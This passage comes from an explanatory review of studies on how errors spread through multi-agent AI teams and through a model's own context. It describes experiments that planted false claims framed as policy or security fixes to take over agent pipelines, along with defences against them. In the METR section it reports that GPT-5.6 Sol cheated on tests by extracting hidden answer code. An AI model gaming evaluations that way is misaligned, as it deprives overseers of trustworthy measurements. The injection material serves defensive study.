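Kim and colleagues tested whether this measure helps predict success, using a regression that also included the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. The coefficient for trace-level amplification was 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between structures better than error propagation does.

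The regression is also weak evidence for that conclusion. Each coordination measure has one fixed value per structure, so the 260 configurations contain only five values of error amplification. Overhead and redundancy also differ from structure to structure, so a regression can hardly separate their effects from those of error amplification. Together, the coordination measures added little. A model that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out data, compared with 37.3% for the full model.

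An orchestrator helped more with some types of error than with others. Single agents failed to use a fact established earlier in the run at a rate of 15.8–25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams and 24.1% for independent teams. An orchestrator helped much less with numerical drift, which covers accumulated rounding and unit-conversion mistakes. The rate was 20.9–24.1% for single agents, 18.3% for centralized teams and 26.4% for hybrid teams. In the bus report, an orchestrator might well notice that the analyst forgot the buses due for retirement. It would be less likely to notice that the fuel column is in gallons, unless two researchers reported different units.

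### Choosing a structure in advance

The study's main practical rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Kim and colleagues call this capability saturation and describe it as their most robust result. The rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two newer test sets.

The regression supports the rule less strongly than they suggest. Configurations on the same benchmark aren't independent observations, and correcting for this raises the p-value of the term that expresses the rule from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term is no longer statistically significant. The single agent's success rate by itself remains significant, with a positive coefficient, but this shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team.

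The regression correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It did worse with newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it always predicted that a hybrid team would perform best, and it was wrong each time. All of these models are now several generations old, so the 45% threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

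### One false statement in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied the spread of an error more directly by planting a single false statement and tracking the share of agents that adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if its output asserted it or depended on it, but didn't count mentions that explicitly rejected it.

The experimenters tested six frameworks with three kinds of structure. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain. AutoGen and CAMEL use a mesh, in which agents broadcast to one another. CrewAI and LangGraph use a star, in which workers communicate through a central agent, the hub. The experimenters put the planted statement, a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source, in the first agent's standing instructions.

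In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents were reviewers. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped as soon as the hub accepted the error and passed it to all the workers. In the meshes, almost every agent adopted it within three steps.

Xie and colleagues describe this process with a formula borrowed from models of contagion. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the false statement at round *t*. In each round, every agent it reads gets one chance to pass the statement on, with probability *β*, and an agent that already holds it drops it with probability *δ*:

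sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that keep the statement from the previous round, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. The product, taken over all the agents that *i* reads, is the chance that none of them persuades *i*. Suppose *β* is 0.4 and the writer of the bus report reads two colleagues that both hold the false belief. The chance that neither passes it on is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the writer adopts it with probability 0.64. Two colleagues that copied the same mistake therefore count as two separate exposures.

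### The growth threshold

When only a few agents hold the statement, the formula simplifies to

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here **s** is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. *A* is a grid with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Each round multiplies the error by roughly (1 − δ) + βρ(A), so it grows at first if

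βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the grid and measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. It is 3 for a mesh of four agents that all read each other, and √3, or about 1.7, for a hub that exchanges messages with three workers. On this account, an error grows faster in the mesh than in the hub team if the agents in both are equally easy to persuade.

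The formula fits the observed curves closely, but the threshold is less informative. The fitted values of *δ* lie between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the statement once they had adopted it. With *δ* so close to zero, practically any team with a feedback loop exceeds the threshold. The fitted *β* varies from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, which suggests that it reflects how the agents were connected as well as how persuadable they were.

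The threshold is misleading for a pipeline. In a strictly one-way chain, no agent's output ever returns to that agent, so the spectral radius is zero and the inequality predicts no growth. Yet 92% of agents in the layered chain that Xie and colleagues modelled ended up holding the false statement. An error can ruin the bus report without feedback, by passing once from the researcher to the analyst and once from the analyst to the writer. The round-by-round formula from which the threshold is derived handles this case correctly. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

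### The position and wording of the error

In the two star frameworks, an error spread much further from the hub than from a worker. When Xie and colleagues planted the statement at the hub, every agent adopted it. When they planted it with a worker, adoption reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The hub can block a worker's error by not repeating it, but no agent sits between the hub and the workers to block an error from the hub.

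This suggests putting the strongest model at the centre, but the scaling study by Kim and colleagues offers mild evidence against doing so. They mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored slightly higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers (42% against 37% with Claude models, for example). The two results are compatible, because a hub that starts with a false claim is dangerous, but a weak hub won't necessarily adopt one if its workers send it good material.

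The wording of a false claim mattered even more than its position. In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, without access to any agent's standing instructions. Plainly stated claims almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic problems, where 46.7% of runs ended with the false claim. When they framed the same kind of claim as company policy or an emergency security fix, it reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32–52%.

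An honest mistake by a researcher agent is more like the plain version than the disguised ones. The near-total adoption in the first experiment therefore probably happened because models learn to obey standing instructions, as well as because of the team's structure. The result is a better guide to what happens when the brief is wrong than when one agent miscopies a number.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work accumulates. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a run, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively, were already contaminated. Correcting an error later therefore leaves more work to redo. But this measure counts work contaminated before the correction, so it would rise even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones.

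### Tracing each claim to its origin

Xie and colleagues placed a checking layer between the agents to contain false claims without rearranging the team. The layer keeps a lineage graph, which records every claim, where it came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The layer checks each claim separately, whereas most filters accept or reject a whole message.

When an agent sends a message, a small language model splits it into separate factual claims. A second model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass through, and claims that contradict them go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. The layer treats all other claims as uncertain. Its fastest setting forwards them with a warning label, the middle setting verifies those from influential agents such as hubs, and the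 strict setting verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer uses GPT-4o mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

| Defence | Runs that kept the false claim out of the result | Runs with a usable result free of it | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracing, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
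| Claim tracing, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Filter on the routes messages take | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The improvement from 32% to 89% is relative to agents that review their own output. In a separate test, teams without any defence kept the false claim out in only 2.2% of runs. The 32% is also an average over plain and disguised claims. For disguised claims alone, the published figures average about 6% for self-review and 86% for the fastest setting of claim tracing. Claim tracing worked less well on LangGraph. When the false claim was disguised as a security fix, all three settings kept it out in 76.7% of runs, so the extra verification made no difference.

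The second column of results shows whether a filter that stops false claims also leaves usable results. The two older filters stopped many false claims, but they tended to halt the work and so left few usable results. Sending back one claim at a time let the rest of the message continue.

Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the layer. When the layer could not block a claim or send it back, it used 34,991 tokens per run and kept the error out in only 3.1% of runs, barely more than with no defence. The final check in the financial pipeline had the same weakness, since it could detect a wrong figure but could not get it corrected.

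Like the gates between those financial agents, claim tracing catches a false claim only if its reference material contradicts it. Confirming claims can also make an error harder to correct. If the layer wrongly confirmed that the bus figures were in litres, it would pass every later statement that followed from that claim and return a correct remark about gallons to its sender as a contradiction.

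### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

An engineer can plant errors in a whole system to see how it behaves, but might prefer to test the agents one by one and predict the system's behavior from the results. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA compares two runs of the same question, one normal and one with a planted error. A language model scores how much the text entering and leaving each agent differs between the runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, REPA estimates two things for each agent *v*:

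change in input = Aᵥ × (changes at the source and in the messages it receives)

change in output = Mᵥ × (change in input)

*A*ᵥ describes how errors from different places combine in what the agent reads, and *M*ᵥ describes how much of the resulting change the agent passes on. Both are matrices, because a factual error in the input may lead to a different kind of error in the output, such as a departure from the sources.

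The method predicts the whole team's response by multiplying these responses along each path and adding the results. Suppose that, for one type of error in the bus report, the analyst passes on 0.8 of a change, the writer 0.9 and the reviewer 0.5. The predicted change in the reviewed report is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 of the original change. If the reviewer also reads the analyst's work directly, a second path adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, for a total of 0.76. If a loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, the method unrolls it into a longer chain and applies the same calculation.

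Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows, including a plain sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. They checked whether it could rank experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded to the error. The average rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the change at the source reached 0.47.

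REPA's advantage in predicting the size of the change was much smaller. Its average error was 0.22–0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25–0.26 for the direct regression. It is therefore more useful for deciding which arrangement is more exposed than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

REPA's lead in ranking may come partly from taking into account where the error enters. The direct regression uses one set of coefficients for all the entry points in a workflow, although the entry point had a large effect in these experiments. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false material was in the input that the agents shared, but by only about 2–4 points when a single agent received it. A separate regression for each entry point would be a stronger baseline.

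The difference between shared and local errors appeared in every combination of model and workflow, including the votes and debates. Independent opinions help when one agent is misled, because the others can outweigh it or leave its answer out, but they help much less when every agent has read the same false brief. The team's structure still had some effect on shared errors. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the workflow with feedback.

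Another weakness in the measurements behind the 0.84 is that the model that scored the changes could see a label describing the planted error, though it was told not to treat the label as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was not fully blind, and that their later check of the scoring models used a different procedure and can't validate the earlier scores.

ErrPropBench-10 was built to test whether the method works beyond the question set used in the main experiments. It contains 1,500 questions in ten groups: seven subjects, from photosynthesis to blockchain, and three existing sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A high rank correlation does not mean that the predicted sizes are accurate. For questions on photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the average error in the predicted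 size was 0.39.

### Repair and retrieval at one agent

An estimate of how errors spread can also suggest which agent to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents, making each return only a placeholder, then allowed one to be restored. A simple rule would restore the agent whose output had deteriorated most. REPA first subtracts the deterioration expected from bad input, leaving the part that began with the agent itself. It found the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for the simple rule, and produced fewer false positives. Restoring the agent that REPA chose raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact teams' 32%.

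A missing contribution is much easier to recognise than a plausible wrong figure, so these results may not apply to upstream assumption errors. The method also needs a fault-free run of the same question for comparison, which a developer can arrange when testing a system but a council waiting for its report doesn't have.

In another test, without planted errors, Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieval, with 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and improved accuracy less. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, choosing one agent with REPA used only 55–60% as many tokens. Its accuracy was 2 points lower on one model, 4 points higher on another, and more than 2 points lower on the third.

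The 19 points reflect both the value of the evidence and the value of REPA's choice of agent. The retrieval test did not include a comparison with a randomly chosen agent or with the last agent in the line, either of which would separate the two. The result is still a reason to consider sending evidence to one well-placed agent before sending it to all of them.

### Chains that reduce errors

The planted-error experiments start with an error and measure how far it spreads. In ordinary use, later agents also rewrite, shorten and correct what they receive. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains on questions in ten fields, with agents that used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The chains showed a falling hallucination score and a slight loss of accuracy.

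They also report an amplification factor, defined as the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's. It was 0.644 in chains of three, which means the score fell from the first agent to the last. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the scaling study's amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams, which is an estimate of wasted work.

The score is an average over all the claims in a response, so an agent can lower it by correcting a false claim, deleting the claim, or adding several safe statements around it. Only correction replaces the false claim with a true one. The slight loss of accuracy suggests that the later agents did some deleting or adding along with any correcting.

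The contrast with the near-total adoption in Xie and colleagues' first experiment probably comes more from the kind of error than from the shape of the team, since both studies include chains. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the false statement had the authority of an instruction and concerned a data source that the agents could not check. In the other study, the errors arose by themselves in answers about general knowledge, where a second model may know better. The bus report contains both kinds. A later agent could correct a wrong statement about how diesel engines work, but it would probably not correct an error in the council's fuel figures.

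A count of how far an error spreads also depends on how it treats agents that object to the error. If the reviewer writes "the analyst treated 40,000 gallons as litres", a scorer that looks only for the false reading would find it in the reviewer's text and record one more infected agent. Xie and colleagues avoid this by excluding explicit rejections. REPA's main scores are more vulnerable because they measure how much an agent's text changes when an error is present, and a warning about the error is also a change. Yu and colleagues score the severity of errors separately to tell deterioration from correction, but the predictions with the 0.84 correlation concern the amount of change. A team whose reviewer reliably flagged errors could therefore look more susceptible on that measure than one whose reviewer missed them.

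## Models that read their own earlier mistakes

Before writing each new output, a model reads its context, which usually includes its own earlier outputs. If the context contains an error, the model may carry a wrong value forward, as the analyst does with the gallons figure. It may also become more likely to make new, unrelated mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and they used their running-sum task to look for it.

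### The running-sum task

The dictionary in this task gives each of 100 common five-letter English words a whole number between −99 and 99, and it stays in the model's context throughout. In each turn, the experimenters name one or more words, and the model adds their values to its running total.

The first two turns below come from a sample run in the paper. The other two, and the slip in the last column, are added for illustration.

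| Turn | Words named | Sum of their values | Correct total | Total after a slip in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 88 − 31 = 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −64 − 32 = −96 | −39 | −29 |
| 3 | adult, fault | 84 − 19 = 65 | 26 | 36 |
| 4 | blind, brain | 68 − 45 = 23 | 49 | 59 |

Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so the run in the last column fails from turn 2 onward. Turn accuracy depends only on whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, so turns 3 and 4 count as correct. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

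The main test gave seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families one word per turn and required them to answer without writing out any working. The best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The operations were easy, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Models were also almost perfect when they only looked up values or only added two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number.

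### Histories with a chosen error rate

Two things could explain why turn accuracy fell over the course of a run. Models tend to do worse as their context grows, whatever it contains, and seeing more of their own errors in that context may also lead them to make more. Context length and the number of errors increase together in an ordinary run, so you can't tell from such a run how much each contributes to the drop.

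Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of context length by rewriting the model's history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. Raising the share of wrong answers leaves the length about the same, so any further decline comes from the errors.

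Both causes reduced accuracy. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a correct history, and worse still as the error rate rose. Greater size largely solved the length problem but did not remove self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the experimenters added errors.

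This may happen because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. This is also how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. A history full of wrong totals works like a set of bad examples, and a larger model may be better at following them.

The rewritten histories are good evidence that errors cause further errors, but they don't show how large the effect is in ordinary use. A run with two slips in 100 turns gives the model a much weaker pattern to continue than a history in which half the answers are wrong. To get more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. But their criteria were loose.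 An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its own history, or it may be unable to come up with a better search.

### The effect of extended working

Qwen3 models can also reason at length before each answer, a mode that Sinha and colleagues call thinking. With thinking on, turn accuracy at turn 100 stayed level as the share of wrong earlier answers rose to 100%.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

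A model that ignores its earlier totals presumably has to add up all the words again. It can do so here because every word and the whole dictionary are still in its context. The analyst in the bus report can't start over from the sources because it never received the researcher's web pages.

Gemma3 models, which did not have this training, still made more mistakes after an error-filled history when asked to "think step by step". This result is harder to interpret because Gemma3 stopped writing out its working unless the earlier turns contained some. The experimenters therefore had to invent flawed working to go with the wrong answers, and the models may have been reacting partly to that.

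Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to recheck the previous total before each new addition. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the rechecking filled its context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better for Gemma3 12B, and the fewer turns it kept, the longer it stayed accurate. Deleting older turns suits the running sum because each total depends only on the previous total and the new words, but an agent that needs an instruction from its first turn would lose it.

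### From step counts to time horizons

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1 managed 100 or more. These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

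The usual measure of long-task performance is now the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the number of steps or the time the model spends working. Success also depends on planning, knowledge and recovery from mistakes, which the running sum leaves out.

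METR's 2026 estimates are high but imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model had completed nearly all of the test's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

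METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). That figure is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the others. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

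Models have improved a great deal even at answering without written working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without such working at probably 15 to 40 minutes and finds large gains on chained look-ups, which resemble half of the running-sum task. A current model answering directly may therefore no longer fail at four steps.

Agents seem to perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated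 both their length and the success rates. But some gap is to be expected, since METR's tasks have mostly been "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can avoid or repair its own mistakes over many hours of work. But a well-defined task normally comes with a correct brief, so a long time horizon is weak evidence of how the model handles errors in its input, such as a column of gallons labelled as litres.

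### Replications and counter-evidence from 2026

Errors also cluster in records of real agent work. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. For example, a difficult stretch of a task can lead to several wrong steps in a row even if none of them influences the next.

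The figures also show a milder pattern than a spiral of errors. If an agent gets the step after an error right 59.6% of the time, and that rate is constant, an average streak of wrong steps lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps. But a run can return to correct steps without undoing the damage. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how a single wrong value affects a model's later answers. Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, processed a long list of records and numbered each answer. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps when its history was unaltered. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10 in each of 20 runs. In all 20, the model continued counting from the false number and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

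This is the first kind of harm, in which a wrong value carries through a series of correct steps. It is not self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' sense, since the model added one correctly every time. When Serval repeated the true count before each new record, every run returned to that count within two steps. But the reminder came from a program that had the right number, so it was an outside check rather than a way for the model to find its own error. The experiment also tested only one small model on a trivial task.

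The main evidence against the claim that thinking fixes self-conditioning is *Contextual Drag*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They gave reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, told them to verify each solution first, and compared the results with attempts made without any earlier solutions. Here are some of their results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

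| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but accuracy also fell on larger sets. On 132 science questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 34.2% with one wrong draft and to 23.3% with two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much more resistant, losing at most about six points, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics.

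Cheng and colleagues told the models outright that the draft was wrong and that they should not copy its answer, but accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, its accuracy stayed far below its normal level. When the Nemotron models had made the same correct judgment, they recovered at least part of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than they had without a draft.

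Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that seemed immune in the running-sum experiment, so the difference probably lies in the task. A wrong total from an earlier turn is just a number, and a model with room to work can get the right one by simple addition. But a wrong draft is a worked attempt at the same difficult problem, so it contains reasoning that the model can follow. If this is right, Qwen3's immunity came partly from having its old working deleted, which was one of the two explanations Sinha and colleagues proposed.

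*Pigeonholing* (2026) provides more evidence that earlier errors can mislead a model on problems it would otherwise solve. GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial problem hardly predicted its success rate on the same problem after two incorrect turns in the conversation (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), so their ordinary performance remained a fair guide to their performance after errors. These correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

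### Transcripts and summaries in a team

Many of the drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came from a different model than the one that read them, so it is the closest of these studies to a handoff between agents. It suggests that an agent that receives another agent's full transcript, including failed attempts, will tend toward the same mistakes. This is an inference, because the models in the experiment were working on the same problem as the draft, whereas the analyst in the bus report does a different job from the researcher.

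A summary can leave out failed attempts. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) compared models that continued from a summary of their reasoning with models that continued from a verbatim copy of its latest part, under the same length limit. Models trained to write useful summaries were more accurate than those that continued from the copy. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) gives a possible reason: summaries often prompt a model to start again, try another approach or verify its earlier work. In both papers, a single model continued its own work.

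But a summary can also leave out information the next agent needs to check for errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how compression can drop safety constraints that an agent received at the start, because they seem irrelevant until the agent violates them. A footnote about US gallons is likely to be dropped for the same reason. The analyst would then have no way to discover that the figure was in the wrong unit.

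For the bus report, these results favour passing on the fuel table with the page it came from and leaving out the researcher's abandoned calculations. The analyst could then check the table against its source without being shown a set of bad examples. None of these experiments tested such a handoff, and Serval's results give a reason to be cautious about adding material, since a list of the record codes seen so far, meant to help the model spot duplicates, also made it lose count in every run.

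### Resisting an error and noticing one

The running-sum experiment tests whether a model can work correctly despite wrong answers in its history, not whether it would notice a false input. If the dictionary gave "alarm" as 98 instead of 88, a model immune to self-conditioning would look up 98, add it correctly and report a wrong total each time, and nothing in the context would reveal the error.

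A model can also get past an error without mentioning it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the experimenters altered one step of a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, then made it continue from there. The model silently bypassed the error in 45.3% of cases, corrected it in 26.9% and reached a wrong answer in 27.8%. Under a simpler scoring rule, the last figure was 43.0%. A silent bypass is as good as a correction when only the final answer matters, but in a multi-agent system the false step stays in the transcript, and the next agent to read it gets no warning.

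Finding the error is a separate skill, and it becomes harder as the record grows. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge the individual steps of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of the runs, their ability to identify the first error fell more than their ability to judge steps in general. Gemini's performance dropped much less with extended reasoning than without it. But extra scrutiny also led some models to mark correct steps as wrong, because they read too much into a rule or imagined one that did not exist.

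## Wrong assumptions in the task, the plan or the data

A wrong assumption can leave every later step valid, as the gallons error did in the bus report. It often gives an engineer no reason to investigate, whereas a wrong answer often fails a test or contradicts something nearby.

Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026) give an example from finance in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. An agent has to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from a file that lists the index's members on each date. The file puts all the members' tickers (short codes such as AAPL for Apple) into one cell, separated by commas. An agent that assumes there is one column per company keeps rewriting its code until it runs out of attempts, and produces no output.

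If the agent instead took only the first ticker in each row, the code would run and produce a normal-looking table of returns, but for one stock instead of the index. The same misreading of the file would cause both this error and the crash, but only the crash would prompt anyone to check. Someone who knows the index might still notice that the returns swing too widely. This second case is hypothetical and does not come from a logged run.

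### Why later checks pass

A check gives evidence about an assumption only if its result depends on whether the assumption is true. Let *q* be the chance that the assumption is false. Let *a* be the chance that the check passes the work when the assumption is true, and *b* the chance that it passes when the assumption is false. After a pass, the chance that the assumption is false is

P(false | pass) = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

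Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fuel column in the bus report has the wrong unit. A reviewer who reads only for consistency passes 95% of drafts whether or not the unit is right, so *a* and *b* are equal, and the chance of a wrong unit is still 5% after one such reviewer, or ten, has passed the draft. If a reviewer instead checks the source page, and passes 95% of drafts with the right unit but only 10% of those with the wrong one, the chance falls to about 0.6% once that reviewer passes the draft.

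*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an agent for company use, describes a checking loop in which the agent acts, observes the result through a different code path from the one that produced it, compares the observation with the original intent, and corrects any discrepancy. Some defects become visible only on this independent reading, such as a formula that evaluates differently than written or a premise that the model half-noticed was false.

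But the loop compares the result with the task instruction, the plan or a list of premises, so a result based on a false assumption passes if what it is compared with contains the same assumption. Rereading the output can reveal a corrupted spreadsheet, but an agent has to reread the council's page to find the mistake about gallons.

An agent can't check an assumption about the task by rereading a source, because only the user has the missing information. *RigorBench* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks and found that most guessed what the user wanted when a request was ambiguous. Those agents scored 0.200 for seeking clarification, and the best scored 0.400.

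### False premises inside routine requests

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested whether models correct a false statement when the request is about something else. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 short requests, each based on a false claim, and reviewed every one by hand. One asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car first reached customers in 2012.

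Each model answered the bare request, then up to ten versions that resembled ordinary work because they added a background (such as the user writing a thesis), a format or length, and an instruction to keep to the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the Tesla date in the bare request, but it described the car's public debut in 2008 when the user wanted formal LaTeX prose for a literature review and nothing beyond the outline.

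| Model | False premises corrected in the bare request | Share of those later accepted in a work request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. They distinguish it from sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a person's stated view or to pressure despite the evidence against it. In correction suppression, the false claim is assumed in the request rather than argued for.

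The last column shows the share of premises that each model accepted without reservation in at least one of the ten versions, so GPT-5.1's 89.6% overstates how often it accepts a false premise in a single request. A separate test, which seems to have used one version per premise, gives a better idea of that risk. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 60.0% of the premises outright, Gemini 3 Flash 58.3%, Grok 4.1 Fast 50.0%, GPT-5.1 30.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 4.0%. The same models accepted between 0% and 5% of the bare requests. The spread between the models suggests that training can change this behaviour a good deal. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

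Some parts of the request raised outright acceptance much more than others. A background alone raised it by an average of 0.4 percentage points, a length limit by 8.9, a mild instruction to add nothing extra by 10.1, and all the elements together by 32.6. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of the premises under a limit of 3,000 words and 14.7% with no limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the effect of the length limit, but GPT-5.1 showed almost no such difference.

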